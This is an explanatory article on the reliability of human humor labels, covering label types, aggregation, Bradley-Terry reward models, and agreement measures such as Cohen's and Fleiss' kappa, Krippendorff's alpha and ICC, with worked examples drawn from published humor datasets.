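# How reliable human humor labels are, and how to train and test models on them

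## What a humor label records

Computational humor is the branch of language technology that tries to make computers recognize, rate and write jokes. Most of its systems learn from examples that people have judged, and researchers test them against more of these judgments. A humor label is a recorded judgment of a joke, such as "funny", "2 out of 3" or "funnier than the other one". The people who judge are called raters or annotators, and they often disagree.

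Suppose five people read the pun "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest" and answer the question "Is this funny?" If three say yes and two say no, a typical dataset gains one row with the text of the joke and the label "funny". The row would be the same if all five had said yes. It also leaves out how many people rated the joke and who they were. If one of the three had said no because of a bad mood that day, the label would be "not funny".

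A gold label is the label that a dataset treats as correct. In the banker row, it is also a hard label, which names only one answer. A soft label gives each answer its share of the votes, here 60% for "funny" and 40% for "not funny". It shows how the votes split, but still omits how many people voted (sixty votes out of a hundred would give the same 60%) and who they were.

### Kinds of label

Some labels record only whether a text is a joke. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson et al., 2021), the humor task in a yearly series of language-processing competitions, collected 10,000 English texts and asked 20 American raters about each: "Is the intention of this text to be humorous?" The instructions told raters to look for a setup and punchline, or for absurd content, so a rater who recognizes a joke but dislikes it should still answer yes. *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis*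 (Castro, Chiruzzo et al., 2018) asked volunteers much the same question about some 27,000 tweets.

Both teams then asked everyone who had answered yes to rate funniness from 1 to 5. Hossain, Krumm and colleagues (2020), in *SemEval-2020 Task 7*, used a scale from 0 to 3 for news headlines in which an editor had replaced one word to make them funny. A rating's meaning depends heavily on whose amusement it describes. Toplyn and Amir (2026) asked seven professional joke writers how funny an audience of typical American adults would find each of the 80 two-sentence texts in their benchmark, *JEST*. Because the writers were predicting other people's reactions, a writer who hates a joke may still have to give it a 3.

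Raters can also pick the funnier of two jokes. In SemEval's *MWAHAHA* (2025), a competition for joke-writing systems, annotators compare texts that different systems wrote under the same conditions. Their choice doesn't measure how funny either text is, since both may be bad. Tikhonov and Ivanov (2026), in *Imfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1*, released 2,543 comparisons from Humor Arena, a site where visitors compare machine-written one-liners and can also answer "both are good" or "both are bad". They left those two answers out of training and used only the wins and losses.

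Website votes are a free source of humor labels. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) starts with about a million posts from r/Jokes, a forum on Reddit, and groups them by length, format and topic. Within each group, the top quarter by score gets the label 1, the bottom quarter gets 0, and the middle half is discarded. A joke that some readers love and others vote down may well fall in that middle half, so this method probably removes much of the disagreement before training. Tikhonov and Ivanov treat the votes as noisy because a post's visibility and timing also affect its score.

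Finally, some labels come from recorded laughter. *Predicting Audience's Laughter Using Convolutional Neural Network* (2017) labels a sentence from a TED talk by whether "(Laughter)" appears in it or immediately after it in the transcript. *StandUp4AI* (2025) covers 3,617 stand-up videos in seven languages and uses software to detect the laughs. In *So You Think You're Funny?* (2021), Mittal, Jeevan and colleagues divided the seconds of laughter in a clip by the clip's length and converted the result to a rating from 0 to 4. All of these merge a whole room's reactions into one signal, which doesn't record the people who stayed silent. Toplyn and Amir add that comics only perform material they expect to work, so recordings contain few failures. The data from Mittal and colleagues are consistent with this. They included 128 clips of TED talks as unfunny material, and exactly 128 clips in their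 dataset are rated 0, which suggests that no stand-up clip was.

### How several judgments become one

The answer to a yes-or-no question is usually decided by majority vote, but researchers handle ties differently. Meaney and colleagues labeled a text humorous when most of its 20 votes were yes or the vote was tied. Castro and colleagues left ties undecided.

Ratings are usually averaged, and the result can change a lot depending on how the average treats people who said the text wasn't humorous. Meaney and colleagues left them out. If 11 raters say yes and give the text 3 on average, while nine say no, the gold rating is 3.0. Counting the nine as zeros would lower it to 33/20, or 1.65. The same team did count "no" as zero when it averaged ratings of how offensive a text was. Leaving the nine out of the humor rating is defensible, since they answered a question about genre and never rated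 funniness, but the 3.0 then represents the opinion of only 11 of the 20 people.

A mean rating also doesn't show how much the judges agreed. One edited headline in the data of Hossain and colleagues reads "5 dead, 9 injured in delay at Fort Lauderdale Airport", where the original had "shooting". Its gold rating is 1.2, the mean of five judges' ratings. The judges could have given it 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, if they all found it faintly amusing, or 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, if two were delighted and three were unmoved or appalled.

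This matters more when means are used to choose between edits. The second half of the 2020 competition asked systems which of two edits to a headline was funnier, and the gold answer was the edit with the higher mean. The organizers ignored pairs with equal means. *Predicting the Humorousness of Tweets Using Gaussian Process Preference Learning* (2020) noted before the competition that the competition's preference labels seemed to rest on aggregated ratings. Suppose five people rate edit A 3, 3, 0, 0 and 0, and all five rate edit B 1. A has the higher mean, 1.2 against 1.0, so the gold label is "A is funnier". Yet three of the five rated B higher and would presumably have picked it.

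A humor label also depends on whose ratings are used. Toplyn and Amir built their gold ratings from the three of their seven writers who spread their ratings most evenly over the scale. They observe that including all seven would keep the order of the jokes much the same but lower the ratings overall, and they defend using the more generous three partly because most chatbots are meant to be agreeable. That is reasonable for a chatbot, but it means that a "2" in JEST depends partly on the choice of raters.

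*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022), a benchmark that uses *The New Yorker*'s cartoon caption contest, states that its tasks cover only average preferences and calls disagreement about what is funny "expected and valid".

### From choices to scores

Developers also use labels to train reward models, which are programs that learn from human judgments to score texts. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes the usual method. Developers collect many prompts with two answers each and ask raters which answer they prefer. They fit the reward model so that preferred answers score higher, then train a language model to write answers that score highly. A developer can also skip the last step and use the scores to choose among texts a model has already written. Tikhonov and Ivanov generated 50 candidate jokes for each prompt and ranked them with a model of human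 preferences.

Raters supply choices, though, and the reward model has to produce scores. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, published in 1952. It gives each joke a score r and sets the chance that a rater picks joke A over joke B at

P(A beats B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.6, the gap is 0.4. Since exp(-0.4) is about 0.67, and 1/(1 + 0.67) is about 0.60, the model predicts that about 60 choices in 100 will go to A. In training, the choices are known, and the software adjusts the scores until the formula's probabilities fit those choices as well as possible.

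Only the difference between two scores matters. Scores of 101.0 and 100.6 give the same 60%, so a score has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore describes a reward model as a proxy and warns against reading it as an absolute measurement. In *From Perception to Punchline*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2025) restrict their reward model for memes further. They compare two memes only when both use the same image, because they doubt that people can reliably judge funniness across different images. The method can also rank whole systems. MWAHAHA's organizers fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the votes to rate the competing joke-writing systems, according to its *Results* page.

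So the formula allows for disagreement, since 40 choices in 100 go to B, but it doesn't explain why people disagree. Every rater might pick A about 60% of the time, or 60% of people might always pick A while the other 40% always pick B. With one score per joke, both cases give a score gap of about 0.4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents observed preferences as a noisy reflection of an underlying strength, and Li and colleagues likewise treat each choice as a noisy observation of a real difference in humor. On that reading, each joke has a true score and disagreement is noise.

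### What a split vote can mean

One of the two raters who voted "no" on the banker pun may have pressed the wrong button, or may have stopped reading the jokes by then. Label noise is variation like this, which does not reflect what the rater finds funny. If one of the "no" votes should have been a "yes", the correct count was four to one.

Or the two may dislike puns no matter when they are asked or who asks them. A stable difference like this between people is a taste difference. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) insist on distinguishing errors, which better training and clearer guidelines can reduce, from legitimate variation, which they think nobody should try to remove. Meaney (2020) similarly argued in *Crossing the Line* that because age and other demographic factors affect what people find humorous, dataset builders should record these factors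 and group the ratings by them.

Raters may also disagree because the question is ambiguous. Suppose two of the three "yes" voters took "Is this funny?" to mean "Is this a joke?", and neither was amused. Then the pun amused only one of the five raters, but the gold label marks it as funny. The two readings can produce different answers even from careful raters with the same taste. Xu and colleagues classify misunderstood instructions as error, but it is useful to separate this case from carelessness because it needs a different fix. Random slips tend to average out as raters are added, whereas an ambiguous question will keep producing two kinds of answer.

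Raters sometimes confuse whether a text is meant to be humorous with whether they find it funny. Castro and colleagues thought the interface of an earlier corpus had blurred "not humorous" with "not funny", so they reworded the question to ask about intent. Meaney and colleagues also asked about intent, and included existing jokes in each batch as a check. They discarded 301 of 2,364 rating sessions, about one in eight, because the rater had labeled fewer than 60% of those jokes as humor. They believed these raters had judged whether they found the texts funny, so the check may have removed some people who were paying close attention.

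The causes can also mix within one vote. Mittal and colleagues told three annotators to rate clips only by how much the audience laughed. They suspect that the annotators judged the content anyway on the clips where the ratings differed most. The one woman among the three consistently rated these clips lower than the two men did, and the reasons the team lists include jokes that were insensitive to women. Differences in taste may therefore have affected ratings that were meant to measure only audience laughter. An agreement coefficient, which measures how far raters agree beyond chance, would reflect that gap but not its cause.

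### Labels as samples

Tikhonov and Ivanov write that gold labels for humor are often better viewed as "samples from a preference distribution" than as objective truth, because annotators disagree and different groups prefer different things. They make this claim in the introduction to their paper on a joke-writing system. Their experiments test ways to predict preferences but do not test the claim.

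A preference distribution is how an audience's judgments divide among the possible answers for one joke or one pair. The audience is the population whose judgments the labels are supposed to represent, such as adults in the United States. If 60% of that audience finds the banker pun funny, the pun's preference distribution is 60/40, and a panel of five raters is a very small sample of it. If the raters are drawn at random, the chance that at least three of the five say "not funny" is about 32%, so nearly one panel in three would give the pun a gold label that contradicts the audience's majority.

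The word "often" matters in the claim because raters can disagree through error as well as taste. Whether the banker pun is a joke hardly depends on the audience, so a rater who says it isn't one has probably made a mistake. How funny it is seems to depend much more on who is asked. Whether the claim holds depends on how much of the disagreement is taste.

If the claim holds, a hard majority label is the wrong training target. Xu and colleagues point out that the major public preference datasets either have a single annotator per example or merge several annotators' votes into one consensus label, which makes a three-to-two joke indistinguishable from a unanimous one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60/40 preference between two jokes corresponds to a score gap of about 0.4. A single hard label, "A is funnier", always fits better with a wider gap, so training on it keeps widening the gap.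 Training on the individual votes avoids this problem, even though each vote names one joke, because the dissenting votes narrow the gap.

The choice of panel also affects scoring. Suppose a system knows the audience perfectly and answers "funny" for every joke that 60% of people enjoy. If the gold labels come from panels of five, the system will match them on about 68% of those jokes. No system could do better without knowing who was on each panel, so 68% is the ceiling for those jokes. Measuring the system against 100% would count chance differences between panels as its errors.

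If raters instead split mostly because of slips and misread questions, the opposite advice applies. The 40% is then largely error, and a reward model that learns to reproduce it is mostly learning the raters' mistakes.

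## Measuring how far people agree about jokes

A dataset builder has to measure how much raters disagree before deciding how much of the disagreement is taste and how much is error. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items to which two raters give the same answer. If two people each label 100 jokes "funny" or "not funny" and match on 70 of them, their agreement is 70%. But two people who chose their labels by tossing coins would still match on about half. Agreement coefficients correct for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance.

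### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, applies to two raters who label the same items. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, gives the formula as

κ = (P_o - P_e) / (1 - P_e)

P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if both raters kept their own mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

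Suppose each rater calls 50 of the 100 jokes funny. By chance, both would call 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of the jokes funny and another 25% not funny, so P_e is 0.50. With 70% agreement, kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. If each rater instead calls 80 jokes funny and they still agree on 70, P_e rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa falls to 0.02/0.32, or 0.06.

| | Each rater calls 50 jokes funny | Each rater calls 80 jokes funny |
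|---|---|---|
| Both say "funny" | 35 | 65 |
| Both say "not funny" | 35 | 5 |
| They differ | 30 | 30 |
| Matches by chance | 50 | 68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |

In the right-hand column, the raters barely agreed about which jokes fail. Each rejected 20 jokes, and they had five rejections in common, compared with an average of four if they had each picked 20 at random.

Some researchers consider it a defect of kappa that it can be low when raw agreement is high. James lists an alternative, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and is steadier when one answer dominates. AC1 is 0.56 for the right-hand column, but the kappa of 0.06 is more useful for learning whether raters can tell good jokes from bad ones.

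Real data shows the same gap. For *Humor in Pixels* (2025), pairs of annotators labeled 2,800 online comics for features such as humor style and the use of sound effects. Their raw agreement was 0.872, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.556. The paper attributes the lower figure partly to imbalance between the labels. For example, 85% of the comics have no sound effects. A two-answer question with the same raw agreement would have about the same corrected agreement if one answer made up 82.5% of the labels.

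Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. For each joke, it takes the share of all possible pairs of raters who match. When three of five raters say "funny" and two say "not funny", there are ten pairs, of which three match on "funny" and one on "not funny", so agreement on that joke is 0.40. In general, if n people rate a joke and n_j of them choose answer j, agreement on the joke is

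P = Σ n_j(n_j - 1) / (n(n - 1))

The average over all jokes replaces P_o in Cohen's formula, and P_e comes from the pooled answers of all the raters.

Fleiss' kappa assumes that every item has the same number of labels, which volunteers rarely provide. *Is This a Joke?* (Castro, Cubero and colleagues, 2016), an earlier paper by some of the team behind the Spanish tweet corpus, therefore reports two values, 0.416 for tweets with two labels and 0.325 for tweets with six.

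### Giving credit for near misses

Krippendorff's alpha accepts any number of labels per item. It can also treat a 1 and a 2 as closer than a 1 and a 5. It works with disagreement rather than agreement:

α = 1 - D_o / D_e

D_o is the average distance between two ratings of the same joke, and D_e is the average distance between any two ratings in the whole pool, regardless of joke. The distance function sets how much each kind of mismatch counts. For unordered categories, the distance is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical ratings, it is often the squared difference, so ratings of 1 and 2 have a distance of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 have a distance of 16.

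Suppose two people rate four jokes from 1 to 5. They give the first joke 1 and 2, the second 2 and 3, the third 4 and 5, and the fourth 5 and 4. Their ratings never match, so alpha is -0.12 with the match-or-mismatch distance, slightly worse than chance. With squared differences, D_o is 1 and D_e is 4.43, so alpha is 0.77. The second value describes these raters much better, since they agree on which two jokes are good.

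Weighted kappa gives similar partial credit when there are two raters. In *D-HUMOR* (Kasu, Rehman and colleagues, 2025), three students labeled 4,379 memes for dark humor and graded its intensity as mild, moderate or severe. For the two students who agreed least about intensity, kappa was 0.46 without partial credit and 0.69 with it. A coefficient for graded answers is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say which distance they used.

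Coefficients also differ in how they treat a pair of raters when one is more generous than the other. James describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa for two raters, unordered categories and no missing labels, but this is only approximately true, and only when both raters use each category at similar rates. Suppose one person finds 80 of 100 jokes funny and another finds only 20 of those 80 funny, and none of the rest. Their labels match on 40 jokes, though they may rank all 100 in the same order. Cohen's kappa is 0.12 because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of "funny" labels. Alpha is -0.19 because it uses the pooled rate instead.

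### What studies have found

The published values come from very different panels. For *ExPUNations* (Sun, Narayan-Chen and colleagues, 2022), five members of a team of ten full-time annotators judged each of 1,999 short texts, nearly all of them puns. For *A Two-Model Approach for Humour Style Recognition* (Kenneth, Khosmood and Edalat, 2024), PhD candidates used definitions of four humor styles to sort texts into those styles or "neutral". Three annotators labeled YouTube Shorts for *When Jokes Cross the Line* (2026), and twenty people rated cartoon captions for *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026). For *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), five experts chose between captions from *The New Yorker*'s contest. The figure for the 2021 SemEval humor task comes from a list of published agreement values in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*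 (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026).

| Question | Study | Year | Raters | Items | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humorous or not? | Castro and colleagues | 2016 | Volunteers | 16,488 tweets from humor accounts | Fleiss' κ 0.416 (two labels), 0.325 (six labels) |
| Humorous or not? | Castro and colleagues | 2018 | 1,271 volunteers, about four per tweet | 27,282 tweets | α 0.571; eleven most active raters 0.6345 |
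| Is it a joke? | Sun and colleagues | 2022 | Five per text | 1,999 texts, mostly puns | κ against the majority 0.58; correlation between raters 0.32 |
| Contains humor? | *When Jokes Cross the Line* | 2026 | Three | 200 videos | α 0.61 |
| Stand-up or not? | *When Jokes Cross the Line* | 2026 | Three | 200 videos | α 0.96 |
| Dark humor or not? | Kasu and colleagues | 2025 | Three trained students | 4,379 memes | Fleiss' κ 0.70 |
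| Which humor style? | Kenneth and colleagues | 2024 | Three per text | Two sets of 100 texts | Fleiss' κ 0.27 and 0.28 |
| How funny? | Castro and colleagues | 2018 | Volunteers who had answered "humorous" | Tweets from the same corpus | α 0.1625; eleven most active raters 0.2635 |
| How funny? | Meaney and colleagues | 2021 | 20 per text | 10,000 texts | α 0.12 |
| How funny? | Sun and colleagues | 2022 | Five per text | 1,999 texts, mostly puns | κ against the majority 0.41; correlation between raters 0.30 |
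| How funny? | *On the Wings of Imagination* | 2026 | 20 | Captions from seven methods | "Cohen's κ" 0.49 |
| Which is funnier? | Zhou and colleagues | 2025 | Five experts | 50 easy pairs, 50 close pairs | Fleiss' κ 0.364 (easy), 0.230 (close) |

People seem to agree more on whether something is a joke than on how funny it is. The clearest case is the 2018 Spanish corpus, where alpha was 0.571 for whether a tweet was a joke and 0.1625 for how funny it was. The second figure means that two people rating the same tweet disagreed about 84% as much as two ratings drawn at random from the whole pool. Castro and colleagues call that result "closer to a random annotation". The eleven most active annotators, who supplied nearly half of the labels, agreed more on both questions, but they still agreed less on how funny a tweet was than on whether it was a joke.

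The alpha of 0.12 for Meaney and colleagues' humor ratings is just as low, even though 20 people rated each text. Spangher and colleagues list 0.52 for offensiveness in the same dataset. Inattention should have lowered both figures, so it is less likely to explain the low agreement on humor by itself. However, the dataset's average offensiveness ratings counted a "no" as zero. If the offensiveness alpha did too, easy agreement on harmless texts would have raised it.

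Harmless or obviously serious texts affect the joke-or-not question in the same way. Suppose the two raters with a kappa of 0.40 label 100 news reports along with the 100 jokes, and both mark every report "not funny". They now match on 170 of 200 texts, and chance agreement is 0.625. Kappa rises to 0.60, although their views of the jokes have not changed.

About half of the tweets Castro and colleagues first collected were random Spanish tweets, and many of these were plainly not jokes. Such tweets raise agreement on whether a tweet is humorous, but they mostly drop out of the second question because only people who had answered "humorous" went on to rate funniness. Agreement rose from 0.3654 in the earlier corpus to 0.571, which the 2018 paper attributes to a clearer interface. The mix of tweets may also explain some of the rise, because volunteers for the earlier corpus labeled only tweets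 from humor accounts, which is a harder task.

The pun data offer a better comparison because Sun and colleagues included only 91 texts that were not puns. The average Spearman correlation between two raters, which measures how similarly they order the texts, was 0.32 for "is it a joke?" and 0.30 for funniness. A yes-or-no answer is coarser than a five-point rating, which tends to lower the correlation, so the true gap may be somewhat wider, but it is still far smaller than the gap in the Spanish tweets. People probably agree more about whether a text is a joke than about how funny it is, but much of the published difference seems to come from texts that hardly anyone would mistake for a joke.

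The choice of measure can change which question raters seem to agree on least. Of the four yes-or-no and rating questions Sun and colleagues asked, offensiveness had the lowest kappa (0.16) when they compared each rater with the majority vote, but the highest correlation between raters (0.34). The majority found only 65 of the 1,999 texts offensive, and kappa is very sensitive to a few votes when one answer is that rare.

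Asking what kind of humor a text contains doesn't guarantee agreement either, although some kinds, such as stand-up, are easy to recognize from the setting. *D-HUMOR* had students practice on 100 memes that experts had already labeled and discuss their disagreements before continuing. Their overall kappa for dark humor was 0.70, but it ranged from 0.59 to 0.86 between pairs of students. The PhD candidates who sorted texts by humor style reached only 0.27 and 0.28. Kenneth and colleagues point out that at least two of the three annotators agreed on 91 texts in the first set and 95 in the second. But with five equally likely answers, random choices would produce such a majority on about 52 of every 100 texts, so these counts are weaker evidence of agreement than they seem.

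### The five caption experts

Zhou and colleagues recruited cartoonists, editors and podcast hosts who specialize in the caption contest. For each of 50 cartoons, the experts chose the funnier caption in each of two pairs. In the easy pair, the crowd had ranked one caption first and the other about 1,000th. In the close pair, the ranks were about 30 and 300. The experts' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.364 for the easy pairs and 0.230 for the close ones.

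The paper describes this as "strong inter-rater agreement" in its main text and "fair to moderate" in its appendix. Neither figure reaches "moderate" on the scale that statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch proposed in 1977, where values from 0.21 to 0.40 are "fair". Each figure is based on only 50 pairs, so it is uncertain by roughly 0.1 or more in either direction, and the difference between easy and close pairs could be due to chance.

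The paper also reports that two randomly chosen experts would agree 77.28% of the time on easy pairs and 67.68% on close ones. Five experts form ten distinct pairs, so 50 items yield 500 comparisons and any agreement rate should be a multiple of 0.2 percentage points, but neither figure is.

Both reported agreement rates fit exactly if the calculation allowed an expert to be compared with himself. Choosing two experts in order, with repeats allowed, gives 25 combinations per item and 1,250 in total. The reported rates are then 966 matches out of 1,250 on easy pairs and 846 out of 1,250 on close ones. But 250 of those combinations compare an expert with himself and always match. Without them, agreement falls to 71.6% (716 out of 1,000) on easy pairs and 59.6% (596 out of 1,000) on close ones.

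This explanation is hard to reconcile with the reported kappas. With two possible answers, Fleiss' chance agreement is at least 50%, so an agreement rate of 59.6% allows a kappa of at most 0.096/0.50, or 0.192, which is lower than the reported 0.230. The number of items may also have varied, since the best expert's accuracy of 85.33% is impossible on 50 items but matches 128 out of 150. Assuming 150 items doesn't remove the conflict, because the two agreement rates would still fit only if self-pairs were counted, and the limit of 0.192 would still apply. Resolving this would require recalculating from the individual votes, which the published figures can't replace. On either reading, these experts agreed only modestly about close pairs.

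Alpha can also overstate agreement when a study compares many joke-writing models and codes each vote by the model that wrote the winning joke. *HumorRank* (2026) used this coding for three annotators' votes on 90 pairs of jokes. If the pairs came from ten equally successful models, two people guessing at random would agree on half of the pairs, because each pair has only two jokes. But two votes drawn from the whole pool would be for the same model only about one time in ten, so alpha for pure guessing would be about 1 - 0.5/0.9, or 0.44. How much this affects *HumorRank* depends on how many models appear in its 90 pairs and how often each wins. Coding the votes as "first joke" or "second joke", in shuffled order, avoids the problem.

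### What the 0.49 for puns measured

Tikhonov and Ivanov support their claim about gold labels with one agreement figure, a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.49 for "pun-related data", which they cite from Sun and colleagues. That figure comes from a footnote about testing a pun-writing program. Three crowd workers judged whether each machine-written pun succeeded, meaning the text supported both senses of the pun word. To qualify, workers had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 16 of 20 examples.

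So the 0.49 measures whether people agree that a piece of wordplay works. A pun can work without amusing anyone, and a worker who misses the second meaning has made a mistake, so the figure is poor evidence that people differ in taste. The same paper's correlation of 0.30 between raters' funniness scores would have been more relevant, and it points to more disagreement.

The main agreement table in *ExPUNations* reports kappas of 0.58 for "is it a joke?" and 0.41 for funniness. These are averages of each rater's agreement with the majority vote, and they are inflated because the majority includes the rater's own vote. If five people tossed coins instead of reading the texts, each person would match the majority whenever at least two of the other four voted the same way as that person, which has a probability of 11/16, or about 69%. The resulting kappa would be 0.375, although no two of these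 people would agree beyond chance.

The same thing happens with ratings. If five people choose among five grades at random, with equal probability, and ties are broken at random, their average kappa against the group's most common grade for each joke is about 0.32. Real raters don't use the grades equally, so this isn't an exact baseline for the 0.41, but a kappa of that size may reflect little real agreement.

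Comparing raters directly with one another, or each rater with the majority of the others, avoids the inflation. For yes-or-no questions, Spearman's correlation equals Cohen's kappa when both raters say yes equally often, and is a little higher when they don't. The correlation on the joke question is 0.32, so the kappa between raters is probably about 0.32 or slightly less, well below the 0.58 in the table.

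There is a similar doubt about the highest agreement value for funniness. *On the Wings of Imagination* reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.49 for 20 raters and calls the agreement "relatively substantial". Cohen's kappa compares only two sets of labels, so a single value for 20 raters must involve a further step. The 0.49 could be an average over pairs of raters or over comparisons with a consensus, and the second would tend to be higher. Until the method is clear, the 0.49 is weak evidence that caption raters agree more than other people do.

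### How much agreement is enough

Researchers often judge alpha against two cut-offs from its inventor, Klaus Krippendorff. He advised relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.67 and 0.80. Every funniness value in the table is far below both cut-offs.

The cut-offs come from content analysis, in which trained coders classify material such as newspaper articles according to written rules. The coders are meant to be interchangeable, so their own opinions should not matter. If two coders disagree about whether an article mentions a tax increase, at least one has misread it or the rules are unclear. Labels for stand-up or wordplay are similar enough for the cut-offs to make sense, and a low value for them is a good reason to rewrite the instructions.

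Funniness is different because raters may disagree without any of them making a mistake. A team could raise its alpha to 0.80 by hiring people with the same sense of humor, or by dropping the jokes that divide them, but either step would make the labels a worse record of what a broader audience finds funny. James cites Wong and colleagues (2021), who argue that fixed thresholds are too rigid for subjective tasks and suggest benchmarks based on whether a new group of raters produces similar results. The cut-offs also apply to agreement between individual raters, and the average of many ratings can be much steadier than any single rating.

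A low coefficient may still be a sign of careless work, and we can't rule that out from the number alone. When Castro and colleagues removed the labels of people who had failed a check on three easy tweets, about 6% of the total, alpha for funniness only rose from 0.1442 to 0.1625. This suggests that blatant carelessness was not the main problem, but three tweets at the start would not catch someone who stopped paying attention later. It is also unclear why the eleven most active annotators agreed more than the rest. They may have been more careful, or people who volunteer to rate thousands of joke tweets may have similar tastes.

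Kappa alone can't show whether raters disagree because they make mistakes or because their tastes differ. The two raters above, who each called 50 of 100 jokes funny and matched on 70, might have the same taste but each press the wrong button on about 18% of the jokes. Or they might make no mistakes but disagree about 15 puns that only the first enjoys and 15 dark jokes that only the second does. In both cases, they would agree that about 35 jokes are funny and 35 aren't, and each would be the only one to call about 15 of the rest funny, so kappa would be about 0.40.

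## Choosing the question, the raters and their number

Most datasets label each joke with its average rating, which can be reliable even when individual raters agree only weakly. Its reliability depends on how many people rate each joke, who they are and what question they answer.

### Why an average can be reliable

A rater who hates puns might give the banker pun a 1, while one who loves them might give it a 5. Averaging over many raters partly cancels these personal reactions and keeps what the raters have in common. To describe this, statisticians divide the variance of the ratings (their average squared distance from the mean) into three parts. V_joke comes from differences between jokes on which raters agree. V_rater comes from some raters being more generous than others. V_rest comes from everything else, including slips and individual tastes for particular jokes.

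The share of the total that comes from V_joke is the single-rater reliability. Its usual measure is the intraclass correlation, or ICC:

ICC for one rater = V_joke / (V_joke + V_rater + V_rest)

Averaging over k independent raters divides the last two parts by k and leaves the first unchanged:

ICC for the mean of k raters = V_joke / (V_joke + (V_rater + V_rest)/k)

If R is the single-rater reliability, this simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published separately in 1910:

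R_k = kR / (1 + (k - 1)R)

Krippendorff's alpha with squared differences is close to the single-rater reliability, R, so the alpha of 0.1625 for the funniness of Spanish tweets suggests an R of roughly 0.16. If the total variance of a rating is 1, then 0.16 of it is shared between raters and 0.84 is not. Averaging four raters divides the unshared variance by four, to 0.21, so the reliability of the average is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.21), or 0.43. With 20 raters, the unshared variance falls to 0.042 and the reliability rises to 0.79, and it takes 48 raters to reach 0.90.

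| Raters per joke | Spanish tweets (R = 0.16) | Puns (R = 0.30) | JEST, all seven writers (R = 0.40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Needed for 0.90 | 48 | 21 | 14 |

The pun column uses the correlation between raters in *ExPUNations*. This correlation ignores whether some raters give higher scores overall than others, so it may be a little high for this purpose.

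A reliability of 0.43 means that if a second panel of four rated the same tweets, the two sets of averages would correlate at about 0.43. The Spanish corpus has about four labels per tweet, but people who answered "not humorous" gave no rating, so many of its averages probably have a reliability below 0.43. The 2021 SemEval data has the same problem. With an alpha of 0.12, 20 ratings would give a reliability of 0.73, but a text that only 11 people called humorous has 11 ratings, which would give 0.60.

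An average rating can be reliable even when raters disagree. A panel of 48 would measure a divisive joke's average well, but the label would not show that the raters disagreed.

### When ten ratings are enough

In *We Are Humor Beings*, Chandrasekaran, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2015) tested how reliable their average ratings were. Ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 6,400 clip-art scenes from 1 to 5. Half of the scenes were made by workers asked to create something funny, and the other half showed everyday situations. The team split each scene's ratings into two groups, keeping each worker in the same group where possible, and correlated the two sets of averages. The correlation rose with group size and gradually leveled off, so they concluded that ten ratings per scene were sufficient.

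The leveling off is weak support for that conclusion, because reliability levels off as raters are added, whatever its starting value. With an R of 0.16, going from five raters to ten adds 0.17 to reliability and going from 15 to 20 adds only 0.05, but the reliability with 20 raters is still only 0.79. Splitting ten ratings evenly leaves five in each group, so the correlation between the groups measures the reliability of an average of five ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula can use that correlation to estimate the reliability of all ten. If the halves correlated at 0.60, the ten ratings together would have a reliability of 0.75.

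Whether ten ratings are enough also depends on which scenes a researcher wants to tell apart. Ratings had a standard deviation of 1.09 for a funny scene and 0.73 for an unfunny one. With ten ratings, the margin of error for a scene's average (twice the standard deviation divided by the square root of ten) is about 0.7 points for a funny scene and 0.5 for an unfunny one. Funny scenes averaged about 2.7, so ten ratings will usually distinguish a funny scene from a dull one that averages near 1, but they won't reliably rank two funny scenes that differ by half a point.

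Chandrasekaran and colleagues conclude from the standard deviations that people agree more about what isn't funny. That may be true, but the standard deviations differ partly because ratings that average near the bottom of the scale have little room to vary. Ten ratings that average 1.1 have to be nine 1s and a 2, whereas ten that average 3 could be all 3s or an even mix of 1s and 5s.

Larger panels are practical when the items are very short. Engelthaler and Hills (2018) had 821 people rate 211 words each for their humor norms, a public list of average ratings for 4,997 English words. Each word received about 35 ratings, which would give a reliability of 0.87 even if R were only 0.16.

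### What JEST's 0.87 covers

Toplyn and Amir report an ICC(2,k) of 0.87 for *JEST*. The 2 means that the same raters judge every text and are treated as a sample from a larger population. The k is the number of raters averaged, here the three writers whose ratings became the benchmark. The value for all seven writers was 0.82. Averaging more raters should increase reliability, so the lower value for the larger panel shows how much the choice of raters mattered.

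This is clearer if we run the Spearman-Brown formula backwards to get the reliability of a single rater. A value of 0.87 for three raters implies a single-rater reliability of 0.69, and 0.82 for seven implies 0.39. These are very close to the paper's alphas of 0.68 and 0.40, which supports using alpha as an approximation. At 0.39, a typical panel of three of these writers would reach only 0.66.

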